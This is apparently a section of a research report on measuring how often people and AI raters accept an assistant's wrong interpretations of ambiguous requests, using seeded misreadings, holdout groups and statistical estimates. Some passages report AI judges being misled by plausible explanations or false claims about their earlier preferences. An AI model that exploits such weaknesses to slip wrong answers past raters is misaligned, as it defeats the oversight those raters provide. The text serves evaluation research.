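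Listing several answers can save people effort. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, where one in five requests was ambiguous, simulated users needed about 35 fewer replies per 100 requests when the model gave several answers than when it asked a clarifying question first, and 15 fewer than when it gave a single answer. But each simulated user had one fixed interpretation and stated it whenever the model left it out, so the list could not change what the user wanted.

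Showing several candidate responses is already common in RLHF. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) notes that annotators for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses at a time. The purpose was to collect comparisons faster. A search found no experiment that tested whether showing people several interpretations of their request makes them less likely to accept a wrong one.

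The list should be in random order. Suppose 60 percent of managers mean "remove people who unsubscribed" and 40 percent mean "keep the 500 highest spenders", but one manager in five, whatever she meant, picks the option at the top. If the spending cutoff always comes first, it gets 52 percent of the choices. In random order, the careless choices split evenly, and removing people who unsubscribed gets 58 percent. Random order keeps the totals a developer needs for training from favoring whichever option is listed first, but it doesn't help a manager who has just picked the wrong one.

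A neutral question, such as "Which customers should get the mailing?", proposes no interpretation and leaves the manager to supply the criterion. The assistant could add facts about the list, since evidence without a verdict was the safest kind of help in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. But questions also have a drawback, because people who had answered questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment later accepted more faulty answers.

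*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a good way to test an assistant's clarifying questions. Participants see a photo and try to get an AI image generator to recreate it. They write a request, answer the assistant's questions one at a time, and stop when they like. Their bonus depends on how closely the result matches the photo, so they gain nothing by being easily satisfied. The photo stays on the screen throughout, so it is hard to lose track of the goal. A researcher interested in anchoring could hide the photo after a minute, then compare asking neutral questions with proposing a description of the image. The search found no such comparison.

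### Withholding the interpretation from some people

A developer can also measure the effect of showing an interpretation by hiding it from a random share of users. In the hypothetical case of Model B, people confirmed the model's interpretations 84.5 percent of the time. If the developer hid the interpretations from 200 managers and asked them an open question instead, and 140 of their answers matched the hidden interpretations, the model's match rate would be about 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 64 to 76 percent.

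The gap of 14.5 percentage points between the two groups is roughly the extra agreement that comes from showing people the interpretation. It includes the effects of anchoring, deference and saved effort, as well as agreement from people who hadn't decided and were happy to accept a suggestion. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but the developer learns that the confirmation rate is too high, and by about how much, without having to estimate separately how often people wrongly accept or reject an interpretation.

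The experiments in which crowdworkers labelled quotes with and without GPT-4's suggestions used this design. It has the same strengths when raters judge requests they wrote themselves, but a search found no study that had used it that way. The managers in the smaller group have more work, because they have to write an answer instead of clicking a button. Someone also has to judge whether each written answer matches the hidden interpretation, and that person shouldn't know what the other group confirmed.

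### Watching what people do afterwards

If the manager confirms the spending cutoff but restores the old list the next day, something probably went wrong. Products already record edits and reversals, so checking for them takes almost no extra work, and it can catch problems she didn't notice when she answered.

Keeping a result is much weaker evidence that it was right. The manager may never look at the list again, and she can't recall a mailing that has gone out. People also undo things because they change their minds, like the participant who moved a headset panel from their torso to their head. A developer could allow for this by comparing managers who confirmed an interpretation with managers who wrote out their own instructions. If 6 percent of the first group later reversed the result, compared with 2 percent of the second, changes of mind alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

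People can also act on a misreading while still wanting something else. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 people play investors in a startup. They first worked with an assistant on a letter promoting the startup to other investors. Later they withdrew their money and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter announcing a suspension instead. Forty-five of them sent it, including 11 who still gave cancellation as their final intent.

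A log would show that 45 people accepted and used the letter. Yang had their original instruction and asked about their final intent, so we know that at least 11 of them sent something they didn't want. The other 34 may have come to prefer a suspension themselves, or the letter may have changed their minds. The story had led everyone to cancel, so they may not have cared much whether they cancelled or suspended. No study found in the search compared what authors later kept or undid with an intent they had recorded beforehand.

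### Planting wrong interpretations

A test can show whether people catch misreadings only if it includes some. *AInimation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated their confidence that an AI had interpreted an instruction correctly. Animations linking the instruction to the response raised their confidence by 0.62 points on a five-point scale. The researchers warned participants that the AI was imperfect, but every response was faithful, so an animation that made people more confident in any interpretation, right or wrong, would have produced the same result.

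Seeded misreadings, which are deliberately wrong but plausible interpretations, solve this problem. The share that people accept estimates a, the false acceptance rate. Yang's suspension letter is close to a seeded misreading, though it was a finished letter rather than a statement of what the assistant thought people meant.

Suppose 200 managers have written down what they wanted. The developer shows each of them an interpretation that conflicts with her note, and 120 accept it. The estimate and its 95 percent interval are:

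a = 120/200 = .60

.60 ± 1.96 × √(.60 × .40 / 200) = about .53 to .67

If the confirmation rate C is .845, the false rejection rate r is .05, and a is .60, the correction formula gives a match rate of (.845 − .60)/(1 − .05 − .60) = .70. The table shows how the match rate changes with a.

| False acceptance rate (a) | Match rate (q) |
|---|---|
| .40 | .81 |
| .53 | .75 |
| .60 | .70 |
| .67 | .63 |

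So the uncertainty in a alone gives a range for q of about .63 to .75.

The developer can estimate r by showing managers faithful paraphrases of their notes and counting the rejections. If 10 out of 200 managers reject one, the estimate of r is .05, with an interval of about .03 to .09. That interval alone allows any match rate from about .66 to .79. With both sources of uncertainty, the range is roughly .62 to .80, and halving its width would take about four times as many tests of each kind. The paraphrases also need to be worded the way the model would word them. If they repeat the manager's own words, she will accept them more readily than the model's correct interpretations, and the estimates of both r and q will be too low.

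Seeds that are easier to reject than the model's real mistakes are a more serious problem. Nearly every manager would reject "keep customers whose names start with B", for example. If unrealistic seeds gave an a of .40 when people really accept 60 percent of the model's misreadings, the estimated match rate would be too high, at .81 instead of .70. How often people catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. In Beck and colleagues' emissions study, people caught most misspelled numbers but missed most of the errors that required them to apply a definition.

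The best source of seeds is therefore the model. The developer could have it generate many interpretations of each message, then pick one that the manager's note rules out. Yang's experiment was realistic in this way. In a separate test of six models, a simulated user decided that a company should stay private and asked for an email to the board. In 36 of 90 cases, the model wrote that the company was only pausing or delaying its plans to go public.

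The notes matter here too, because an interpretation that looks wrong to the developer may be what a manager wanted. If 20 of the 200 seeds were accidentally correct and people accepted 19 of them, the false acceptance rate would be 101/180 (.56) instead of 120/200 (.60).

However, writing a note probably makes people harder to mislead, because they have just put their intent into words. The false acceptance rate measured on these managers could therefore be lower than the rate among people who don't write notes. Collecting the notes a day earlier might reduce the effect. The developer could also compare how often people with and without notes confirm the model's ordinary interpretations. If the rates differ, writing the note has changed how people answer.

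### Telling people about the planted errors

Seeding deceives participants, so researchers need to tell them about it afterwards. Wu gave all 50 participants in the swapped-choice experiment a written explanation and the option to withdraw their data, and none did. Yang told participants at the end of the session that the researchers had written the assistant's responses in advance and that the people and companies were fictional.

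A test on real requests requires more care. A manager who accepts a planted interpretation could lose customers, so the system must not act on it. As soon as she answers, the system should disclose that the interpretation was planted, show it next to her original note, and ask what she wants done. Nobody should ask her to justify her acceptance before this disclosure, because people who gave reasons for altered political answers in Strandberg and colleagues' experiment showed larger shifts in attitude a week later.

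Telling people in advance that some interpretations are deliberately wrong would be more honest, but they would then check for mistakes more carefully than usual, and the estimate of *a* would be too low. Using volunteers who agree in general terms to tests that may involve misleading material seems a reasonable compromise, although they may also be more attentive than ordinary users, which would lower the estimate too.

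### Using AI raters instead of people

AI raters are cheap and don't get tired, so a developer may want them to judge whether the model's interpretations are right. These raters have no prior intent, so they can only be outside raters, and experiments show that the text they are given can affect their judgments too.

Nine of the 15 models that Wu tested almost always objected to a false claim about which response they had preferred, but the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent of cases. The models were more easily misled when their original preference was weak. Four of the 15 accepted the claim significantly more often when they could not see their written reasons. Six of the 15 objected to nearly every false claim with or without those reasons, so some models apparently went back to the responses themselves.

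Explanations that support a wrong answer can also mislead AI raters. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The answers stayed the same whether or not an explanation came with them. On average, the models rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7 percent with an ordinary justification, a drop of 12.7 percentage points. The drop was 13.8 points when the explanation was step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments misled the models no more than ordinary justifications did, with a drop of 12.5 points.

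With an ordinary justification, the models also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6 percent, compared with 23.3 percent without one). They became more willing to accept answers in general, but their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. People's answers shifted in much the same way after the assistant's questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer looking only at accuracy would hardly notice that the raters were missing more mistakes.

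Explanations with nothing specific about the answer didn't have this effect. Two models were exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna was misled on a second set of questions. Knowing the answer didn't fully protect the models. On a set of easy questions that they answered correctly 93 percent of the time, persuasive arguments reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 percent.

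Cai and colleagues tried several remedies on ten of the models. One, which resembles asking people first, required the model to answer the question itself before judging. This raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13 percent compared with explanations alone. An instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25 percent, but the effect varied widely, with one model gaining 22.7 percentage points and another losing 1.0. A developer would have to test the remedy on the model they planned to use.

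These models could at least check each answer against an image. An AI rater judging "keep the 500 highest spenders" has only the manager's short message and any reasons the assistant gives. The task suits the rater better once she has written her note, because it can compare two texts without guessing what she meant. The developer should still hide the assistant's reasons from the rater and have people check a sample of its decisions.
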